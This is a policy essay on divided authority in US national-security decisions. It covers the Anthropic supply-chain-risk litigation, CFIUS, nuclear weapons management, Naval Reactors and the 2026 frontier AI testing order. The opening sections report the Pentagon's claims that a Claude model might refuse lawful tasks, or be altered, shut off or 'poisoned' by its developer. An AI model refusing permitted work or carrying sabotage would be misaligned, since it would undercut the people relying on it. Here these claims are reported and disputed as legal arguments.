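The government had a substantial argument about reliability. An army that plans an operation around an AI model needs to know that the model will perform the tasks it is given. Anthropic trains Claude and builds restrictions into it, so a future version might refuse a task that the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product. On this view, depending on the company is no safer if it has good intentions.

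The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the government's stated reasons for the designation appeared to be a pretext. Judge Rita Lin, who issued the ruling on 27 August, relied mainly on evidence from the department's own papers and conduct.

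The timing was the plainest problem. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page risk memorandum on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Officials had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had documented no supply chain concern before the announcement. On 4 March, with the designation already signed, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which few officials would tell a company they believed likely to sabotage military systems.

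The stated danger also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut the company's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. A week later Michael dropped that claim and described a risk from future updates instead. By the summer the government's lawyers were warning that Anthropic might "poison" a new version. The department had used Claude for about two years but did not identify the danger until the contract dispute became public, although a department may refine its reasons as it learns more about a technology.

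The Pentagon did not explain why a milder remedy would fail. The law required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and to discuss with Congress the ones he had considered, but the six identical notices he sent contained no such discussion. An obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The government also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with the company.

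Judge Lin applied a version of the mixed-motive test. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to show it would have taken them anyway. She found that the company's bargaining position alone could not explain the government's response, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years without penalty. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

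The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the other statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" changes to Claude that would stop it from performing national security work. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

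Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The statute in the Washington case ends its list with "otherwise manipulate", and the majority decided that manipulation need not be malicious, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

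The judges also disagreed about motive, which the wording does not explain. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's criticism had caused the government's measures. The Washington majority found "no causal connection" and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. In an April order, the same three judges had already described a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces that order. The judges were also reluctant to interfere with military procurement during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them contrasting financial harm to one company with judicial management of how the department obtains AI in an active conflict.

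The contract dispute is a natural reason for the government to remove Claude from military systems and to keep contractors from using it in military work, and the Washington ruling permits both. It does not explain well why the government would tell a contractor to end unrelated business with Anthropic, or tell civilian agencies that had no quarrel with the company to drop it. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation explains those broader measures more convincingly. Either a real concern about reliability or a wish to punish could explain the narrower ones.

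On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that it raised no legal question of broad significance. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that such petitions rarely succeed but sees a better chance here, given the dissent and the conflict with California.

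For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and from its contractors' work for it, while the California ruling remains in force against the wider measures. Congress may change the law. A defence bill under consideration in July would have barred the government from designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

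### Whether shared authority makes pretext harder

A second agency can expose a weak objection by declining to support it. Outsiders had grounds to question the case against Nippon Steel largely because they learned that Defense, State, Justice and the Treasury did not share it. No comparable group of agencies reviewed the Anthropic designation. The Pentagon's regulations provided a modest check by requiring a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who was not negotiating the contract. Michael's office wrote the assessment instead. He said a reorganisation had made his office responsible for AI supply chain risks, but the department had not changed the regulation.

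Consulting more departments would probably not have stopped the designation. After the president's announcement, at least eight other agencies ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most within hours. An internal State Department instruction gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS", meaning the president. These agencies were following an order and had no duty to assess the risk, so their compliance does not show they agreed. But it suggests officials are unlikely to contradict a president who has already made a public decision. Members of CFIUS did disagree with Biden's known position on steel, but they had a statutory duty to assess the deal and could do so in confidence.

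Their disagreement still did not save the deal, because CFIUS works by consensus and one or two departments could send the case to a president who had promised to block it. An interest group that wants to stop a foreign purchase therefore needs to persuade only one member if it knows that the president is on its side. A majority rule, like the one used in export licence appeals, makes this harder because a department with a pretext would have to find allies. The four departments could still share a political motive, especially if it came from the White House.

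Shared authority can also make it harder to prove that a security objection was a pretext. Judge Lin could compare Michael's memorandum with his emails because one department had made the decision and the law required written findings that a court could review. In a CFIUS case, the members' reasons are spread over several confidential files, and courts cannot review the president's findings. A company might learn from the press that the trade representative had objected but have no document to check her reasons against.

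Whether a false security objection is corrected depends largely on whether someone independent can read the classified file. If a department invents a risk to help a domestic manufacturer, eight other departments may recognise that the risk is invented, but they cannot correct it if the president wants the same result, and secrecy stops them from telling the public. A judge or inspector with access to classified material could compare the stated reason with the evidence, even if a single department had made the decision. Also publishing which members objected would show whether the agencies with relevant expertise agreed, and would expose less intelligence than publishing their reasons. However, some officials might soften an honest objection if they expected to defend it in public.

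## Failures that no agency owns, in nuclear programmes and elsewhere

Secrecy can hide an official's mistake as well as a false motive. But even when the facts come out, it may be hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a bad joint decision, because many officials contributed to it in different ways. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands.

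### The problem of many hands

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that two common ways of assigning blame are unfair. Blaming individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let a leader "take responsibility" without facing any consequences. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Thompson would rather ask whether each person helped cause the harm, by acting or failing to act, and whether they had a real excuse, such as ignorance that was not their own fault.

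Suppose the Defense Department lets its 30 days run out on an application to export AI chips, Commerce approves the sale, and the chips turn up in a foreign weapons laboratory. The Defense reviewer says that Commerce would have approved the sale anyway. The Commerce officer says that any colleague would have signed once Defense had raised no objection. Thompson rejects this kind of excuse because it would clear each official in turn and leave nobody responsible. He also would not excuse the Commerce officer for failing to foresee this particular diversion, because the officer should have foreseen that mistakes of this kind were likely when nobody at Defense had read the file.

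Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that Thompson was too quick to conclude that responsibility is hard to assign even in principle. In another paper, they separate cases where nobody is responsible for an outcome from cases where different people are responsible for different features of it. The chip example belongs to the second group. The reviewer is responsible for staying silent and the officer for signing, though neither fault seems as large as the harm.

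Thompson accepts that individual faults, even added together, often don't account for all the damage. He proposes appointing someone in advance to watch how the organisation works and correct or report its defects. If that person neglects the job, it is clear who is to blame. Overseers need to be independent, but they also need inside knowledge, which they often get from friends in the organisation they are watching.

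An inquiry that names no one makes such repairs harder. The commission on the September 2001 attacks avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the political reasons but points out that nobody can redesign an office without knowing which decisions its holder made and what else they could have done.

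Thompson sometimes favours dividing responsibility over putting one agency in charge. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, several agencies oversaw offshore drilling and none had overall authority. The main one was supposed to both promote drilling and make it safe. The government later split that agency into three, which Thompson approves of, and Thompson would also add a citizens' council to question the experts. The split puts more agencies in charge of drilling, but each has a narrower duty that is easier to check.

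### When a second check helps

The usual reason for involving a second agency is that it may catch what the first misses. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two independent brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together only one time in a hundred.

People who back each other up are less independent than duplicate brake circuits because they know about each other. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) applied this point to nuclear sites, where many experts wanted more guards after the 2001 attacks. A guard may watch less carefully if he thinks a colleague is watching too, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers may also take greater risks because they trust the backup. Sagan explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger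 this way. Managers at the company that made the boosters wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint that worried them had a second seal, which the cold had also weakened. Other accounts of the accident put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's rules for accepting risk.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thinks Sagan's warning is sound but leaves open how much a second guard weakens the first. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn tries milder assumptions, in which each extra guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, assuming the guards succeed or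 fail independently.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each keeps 85% per extra guard | Each keeps 95% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards do better than one in every column. They would do worse only if each became so careless that his own chance fell below 50%. Shirking is therefore a stronger argument against a fifth or sixth reviewer than against a second. Bunn found no public data on how strong the effect is, and he mentions effects in the other direction. For example, guards may run from a fight they expect to lose but stand their ground as part of a larger force. A licensing officer may likewise prepare a file more carefully if Defense is going to read it.

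Shared errors are a more serious problem. Sagan's example is an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing all power would be 10% with one engine, about 8% with two and nearly 12% with three. *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan's simulation study of guard forces, found that shared failures could make a larger force less safe than a smaller one, whereas shirking mainly wasted effort and made shared failures worse. The simulation uses Sagan's assumptions, so it tests his logic but provides little evidence about real guards.

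Government reviewers who rely on the same evidence can make the same mistake. The members of CFIUS share one threat analysis, so if it omits a buyer's links to a foreign army, all nine reviewers may miss them. A second agency's review is most useful when the agency has its own sources, must reach a conclusion before hearing the others', and cannot skip the work unnoticed. In export licensing, an agency that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection, so it can easily skip the work.

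Whether adding agencies helps also depends on their aims. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a political leader who can give a task to one agency or several. Using several can help if none of them shares the leader's aims. If one does, adding others helps less and may even make the outcome worse, because each agency may leave the effort to the others.

### Who answers for the nuclear stockpile

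The Pentagon sets the requirements for American nuclear warheads and pays for the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry them, but it does not pay for the warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs and builds those in laboratories and factories run by contractors, with money from the Energy Department's budget. The Pentagon can therefore ask for more warheads without offering a cut elsewhere, and an energy secretary who wants to save money does not have to plan the country's defence around the cuts.

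Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council in 1986 to coordinate the Departments of Defense and Energy. Every year the council prepares the memorandum the president uses to set the size and make-up of the stockpile. It also approves the main steps in warhead programmes and compares the NNSA's budget with military needs, but it cannot move money between the departments.

In 2013 Congress appointed a panel to examine how the government managed this work. Its leaders were Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's nuclear forces. Augustine told a 2014 hearing that the "NNSA experiment" had failed and that the agency had lost the trust of its Pentagon customers, Exchange Monitor reported. Its customers no longer believed it could deliver weapons and major facilities on time and within budget.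 Mies added that the two departments had no affordable joint plan for the future of nuclear weapons, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014).

Some of these faults had little to do with sharing the work between departments. Augustine told the hearing that people responsible for a task often found their decisions "ignored or overturned", and that NNSA officials and the weapons laboratories mistrusted each other. Both the NNSA and the laboratories belong to the Energy Department, so that mistrust could have arisen without the Pentagon's involvement. The missing joint plan is better evidence of a failure between departments.

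The panel's final report in November 2014 made 19 recommendations and called the existing structures "inefficient and ineffective", according to a summary by the National Academies. Mies (2016) later testified that nuclear weapons had become "orphans" because neither civilian nor military leaders paid them enough attention. The panel wanted the White House budget office and the National Security Council to review both departments' nuclear programmes together every year. This would make someone above the two departments responsible for checking that their plans fit together.

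In 2019 the National Academies found that the NNSA and the Pentagon were working well together and that relations had improved since the panel's report. But they warned that no major disagreement, missed delivery or shortage of money had tested the relationship recently.

The NNSA's head, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, wanted nearly $20 billion for fiscal year 2021, while Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette and the White House budget office favoured less. President Trump sided with Gordon-Hagerty in January 2020 after Republican senators lobbied him. According to press accounts, the White House found the money by cutting a submarine from the Navy's request, so the armed forces ended up paying for the warheads without having chosen to.

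The Senate Armed Services Committee then tried to give the Nuclear Weapons Council more power over the NNSA's budget. Brouillette objected that this would weaken his control of his own department. Under the compromise Congress passed, Energy must show the council its proposed weapons budget before sending it to the White House. If the council thinks the amount is too low, Energy has to include the council's view with its request. Gordon-Hagerty resigned in November 2020, reportedly at Brouillette's demand.

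The new procedure records who asked for less, so it should be harder for either department to blame the other for a shortage of money. But warhead work also runs late for other reasons. The law requires the NNSA to be able to make at least 80 plutonium pits (warhead cores) a year by 2030, and the agency has acknowledged that it will miss the date. In January 2023 GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the NNSA had neither a complete schedule nor a full cost estimate for the work. The NNSA is clearly responsible for those two omissions, even though the Pentagon and Congress helped set the target.

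### The nuclear talks with Saudi Arabia

Under the Atomic Energy Act, American companies can export reactors only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The State Department must negotiate the agreement, with technical help and consent from the Energy Department. The Energy Department can also authorise companies to share certain nuclear technology abroad, if the State Department consents. It issued seven such authorisations for Saudi Arabia from 2017 to 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026).

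The members of Congress who requested an audit of the Saudi talks believed that the Energy Department had taken the lead from the State Department, according to their letter, published by Vote Smart. The resulting GAO review, *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020), identified eight occasions on which American and Saudi officials discussed nuclear cooperation and five more on which the energy secretary may have discussed it. State took part in the formal rounds of 2012 and 2018, but the auditors could not establish whether it had authorised, or even known about, several contacts that Energy led.

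One of these contacts was a September 2019 letter in which the energy secretary told his Saudi counterpart what conditions the United States wanted. Neither department would confirm that State had approved it. Officials told the auditors that State would "by definition" have led any negotiations, and that a conversation without State in the room did not count as a negotiation. By that definition, Energy could discuss any condition with the Saudis without breaking the rule.

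Congress was also supposed to receive full and current information about the talks. One committee employee told the auditors that officials had said they had no duty to report because there were no negotiations. But in September 2019 an assistant secretary of state told a hearing he could not discuss details because negotiations were under way. After the formal round of March 2018, the two main foreign affairs committees apparently waited more than a year for a briefing, and several employees learned of developments from the press or the nuclear industry.

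GAO could not prove that Energy had overstepped its role. State, Energy and the National Security Council withheld much of the information it asked for. A single department could also have kept information from Congress, and one former committee employee said the agencies had shared too little in earlier years too. But the unclear roles made it easier to avoid questions, because State could describe Energy's contacts as something other than negotiations. As a simple part of the remedy, State was contacting the committees every quarter by July 2021 to arrange briefings, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented.

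The audit also describes a possible gap in the risk assessment. Before Congress considers an agreement, the intelligence services must analyse the partner's export controls, but the law does not require them to judge whether the partner intends to build a bomb. This matters for Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran got one. State Department officials said they consulted the intelligence services more widely than the law required. If they stopped, the intelligence services could legally leave the question out.

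Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the agreement allows the kingdom to enrich uranium and does not require the Additional Protocol, which would give international inspectors wider access. Earlier talks had stalled mainly on these two points. Critics fear that the deal brings a Saudi bomb closer. Defenders reply that the kingdom could otherwise have bought reactors from China or Russia on weaker terms. Congress had 90 session days to object, and in December AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to take effect that month.

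According to the Congressional Research Service, the press has reported that the administration waived a restriction that would have held up an agreement without the Additional Protocol. The administration as a whole made that decision, so confusion between departments does not explain these terms. Voters can hold the president responsible for it, whichever department did most of the negotiating.

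### Two gaps around CFIUS

When CFIUS approves a deal with conditions, some member agencies have to check for years that the companies comply. In April 2024, GAO reported that this work had grown and that agencies had trouble finding enough staff for it. The committee also had no written procedure for deciding whether to punish a breach. Each agency hires its own monitors, so if Defense has too few people to inspect a factory, Treasury cannot simply send some.

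CFIUS does punish some breaches. In August 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty, the largest it had ever imposed, against the telephone company T-Mobile, which had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had not reported some of the incidents promptly. The penalty suggests that the committee can act firmly once it knows about a breach, but it is little help in estimating how many breaches the committee's monitors miss.

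The other gap concerned foreign purchases of farmland, some of it near military bases. Under a 1978 law, foreign buyers must report their purchases to the Agriculture Department, which collected the information mainly to track who owned American farms. In January 2024, GAO found errors in the records, including a large Chinese-linked holding that the department had counted twice. Defense officials told the auditors that they needed more precise information, and more often than once a year.

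The farmland problem arose because the Department of Agriculture, which had useful knowledge, was outside CFIUS. The department had little reason to design its forms for security reviews, and CFIUS members had no authority to change them. In March 2024 Congress gave the agriculture secretary a part in the committee's farmland cases. The department now has more reason to share what it knows, but it still has to correct its records. The change also adds a participant to a committee that already has trouble dividing its work.

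### Naval Reactors

The Energy Department and the Navy jointly run the programme that supplies and oversees the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, but one person is in charge. Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan signed in 1982, gives the director of Naval Reactors a post in both departments and a normal term of eight years. He is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. If a part fails at sea, he cannot blame another department's design, and he will often still be in office when the results of his decisions appear.

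The programme says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This is an impressive record, but the programme reports it itself, and the civilian nuclear regulator does not license the Navy's reactors. The claim also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, and Navy investigators thought flooding had probably led its reactor to shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to surface. The programme does not count this as a failure of the reactor.

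In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors at a reactor training site had been cheating on examinations, apparently for years. Having a single accountable director had not prevented the cheating or exposed it early. But the director explained it to the press himself, and the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors.

Naval Reactors and the warhead programme depend on the same two departments, yet they had very different reputations at the time of the Augustine–Mies report. Energy and Defense can therefore share nuclear work and keep responsibility clear. It is harder to say how much of the difference is due to the director's position, because Naval Reactors also selects its officers strictly, builds many reactors to similar designs and has had steady political support, while the NNSA has to restore old factories and make parts that the country had largely stopped producing. The Exchange Monitor reported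 in 2020 that the National Academies' final review did not endorse a specific fixed term for the NNSA's administrator and pointed instead to a recommendation in the Augustine–Mies report. Even a long fixed term would give the administrator only part of the control that the director of Naval Reactors has.

The model would be harder to apply to export licences or foreign takeovers. Both of Naval Reactors' parent agencies want a safe reactor that works, whereas a licensing body has to weigh trade against danger. An official responsible for both might end up like the offshore drilling regulator, whose duty to promote the industry got in the way of safety. The results are also harder to judge. A leaking reactor is soon noticed, but a dangerous export may stay hidden for years, and nobody may ever find out that a refusal was unnecessary. With one person in charge for eight years, no second agency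 could correct a steady bias towards approval or refusal.

Governments could still use the idea for narrower tasks. Several departments might still decide together whether to approve a takeover, while one named official was responsible for monitoring every mitigation agreement and had the staff to do it. The official's role would be close to that of Thompson's overseer. The official would have to find out whether the companies had kept their promises and tell the committee if they had not, but would not have to answer for the original decision.

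## Who tests frontier AI models in the US government

US testing of frontier AI models, the most capable systems from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, has no equivalent of the director of Naval Reactors. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, assigns the work to three departments and requires them to consult three other offices. The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models by then.

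### Who acts and who gives advice

Fear of cyberattacks prompted the order. AI models had become good at finding old, unnoticed flaws in software. In April, Anthropic announced it would give its new model Mythos to selected partners first so they could strengthen their defences before a wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) requires the departments to develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework through which developers can show new models to the government. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, and Homeland Security acts through CISA, which protects civilian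 government networks. The NSA director decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

| Office | Designing the tests and the framework | Setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury secretary | Acts | Not named |
| NSA director, for Defense | Acts | Decides |
| CISA director, for Homeland Security | Acts | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director, for the White House chief of staff | Consulted | Consulted |
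| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce secretary, through the standards institute NIST | Consulted | Not named |

Commerce has the weakest position in this chart, although CAISI is part of NIST, a Commerce agency. The NSA director may ask for Commerce's view on the threshold but does not have to. The Treasury, a civilian department, is among the three that act, but this did little to strengthen the civilian side. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in model testing.

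The wording leaves some doubt about who judges an individual model. The NSA director is to determine the threshold, but Defense One (2026) understood the wording to mean that the NSA also decides which models meet it. The difference matters because a model's score depends on how long the testers work with it and what tools they give it, so whoever runs the tests has some control over which models meet the threshold.

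The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as the lead for the tests and the Treasury as the lead for the framework, but the order assigns both tasks to the same group. The paper adds that the order does not make clear which organisations should do the technical work, and that the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated.

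The threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI has examined models for biological and chemical weapons risks too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, and section 3 makes no agency responsible for examining it.

### Release is the default

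A developer that declines to take part in testing may still release its model. It may also release the model if the agencies test it and cannot agree on how dangerous it is, because section 3 gives none of them the power to stop the release. AI chip exports, by contrast, are blocked by default. In the veto-player model, an agency that wants more caution needs the consent of both the other agencies and the developer, and the developer is usually content with the default of allowing release.

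The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. It does not forbid mandatory licensing outright, and officials can still use their powers under other laws. That same month, for example, the Commerce Department used its export controls to suspend access to two Claude models.

Those powers may persuade a company to volunteer. Suppose a 30-day delay costs a developer $10 million, and a forced withdrawal after release would cost $200 million. Sharing the model would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a withdrawal by more than five percentage points. The actual default therefore depends partly on what developers expect the government to do to a company that refuses. The lobbying firm BGR notes a related fear in the industry that the voluntary system will become mandatory.

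The order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Press reports often wrongly described the 30 days as a review before public release. An article in Just Security points out that the partners could have privileged access indefinitely. If a developer gave the government its model on 1 September, banks and power companies might be able to use it from 1 October, but the order sets no date for public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, so officials gain some influence over who gets early access.

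### The draft that Trump declined to sign

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, but "a few last-minute calls" stopped the draft (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). BGR's analysis mentions reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had raised concerns. Trump was reportedly worried that the order would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026).

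He signed a revised version twelve days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft, and BGR found two notable differences. One was a cut in the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14.

The other difference is that the May draft told the three departments to consult the director of NIST directly, while the signed order names the Commerce secretary, acting through that director. Other departments may find a cabinet member harder to ignore than the head of a technical institute. But the change also means that NIST's scientific advice formally comes from a politician, and Commerce still has only an advisory role.

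The president chose the shorter access period under pressure from the industry and from Sacks, who had no part in the scheme. It was less than the government's security officials had reportedly wanted, but no participating agency is known to have used a veto to shorten it, so it doesn't seem to be a lowest-common-denominator decision. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who used to work for the vice president, thinks Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because the rest of the document survived.

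### CAISI loses its public role

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, and until June 2026 it also published some of its results. Its difficulties began before Trump signed the order.

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The Washington Post reported that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. A tester's ties to a company he has to test are a fair concern, but Burns had already given up his financial stake, and officials could have considered his other ties before they hired him.

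On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five major American developers were taking part. The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within weeks. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

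The same story, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials took the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role, while Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing could delay new products, whoever ran it.

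Asked about these tensions, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called Trump's AI policy a "whole-of-government effort" and said the entire administration was working closely together. She praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

The need to implement the order explains the first two months of CAISI's halt in publication much better than the next three. A temporary halt could have been sensible because agencies were designing a classified test, and a public report might have revealed what it measured. But they finished the framework by 1 August, and CAISI had still not resumed publication in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Members of Congress had been asking for an explanation since August.

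By November the centre also had no permanent head. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after a few months, and the director of NIST was running CAISI in addition to NIST. CAISI had a new name too, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that an order Trump signed on 29 September had told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

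Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it instead mentioned a new task force, a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science and technology council, and continued American leadership.

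Another argument for bringing the centre closer to the president is that it might gain prominence and perhaps money. It clearly needs more influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as having some of the best technical staff in Washington but little effect on decisions. Before Commerce suspended the two Claude models, CAISI seems to have tested one of them, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities, but the outcome depended mainly on whom the president listened to. A centre that reported to the president's staff would have a better chance of being heard in such a dispute.

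Funding is less certain. Congress appropriates $10 million a year for the centre, and the White House cannot increase that amount by itself. It can find smaller amounts elsewhere, such as the $10 million loan that a government technology fund is paying the centre over two years.

Under an informal arrangement, the White House could change a finding while the Commerce secretary remained formally in charge, and the secretary might not know who had made the change. A formal transfer to the White House would carry the same political risk, but Congress would know whom to ask. The centre could publish its results under either arrangement, which would be the simplest protection against interference.

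### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The administration delayed and then approved the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the framework was ready. According to Transformer, CAISI was only peripherally involved. The executive order gives nobody the authority to approve a model, and OpenAI had no duty under it to wait. If OpenAI waited because it feared other measures, the voluntary review had a similar effect to a licence, but without published criteria or a right of appeal.

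A framework could have made such cases more predictable. A White House official confirmed in August that the agencies had finished it on schedule, and the White House invited companies to a briefing on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. But tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of an Axios report, reports that three of them had commented on a draft. The two accounts are compatible if the companies saw the draft but not the final version.

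The White House did not publish the framework. Some of it has to be secret because the order requires a classified test, but an official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily release unclassified material either.

One defence of this policy, in Semafor's *View*, is that the reviews give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could help it both attack and defend computer systems, so it would want to keep it private. By this account, the reviews are not really meant to certify models as safe, since nobody yet knows how to do that and private companies understand the subject better than the government does.

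This argument supports hiding test questions and results, but it gives little reason to hide the procedure. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could withhold dangerous details and still publish its definitions and general criteria. Without them, people may suspect that whether a company passed depended on its political connections.

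Secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies that attended the briefing can plan their tests and release dates around the framework, while the others must decide whether to volunteer for a process they have not seen. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most employees at the large companies have no security clearance, so researchers there may not know whether the model they are training will pass the threshold.

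The framework was still unpublished in September, when a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

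### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. On 4 October he announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report to him, so its report is due at the start of February 2027.

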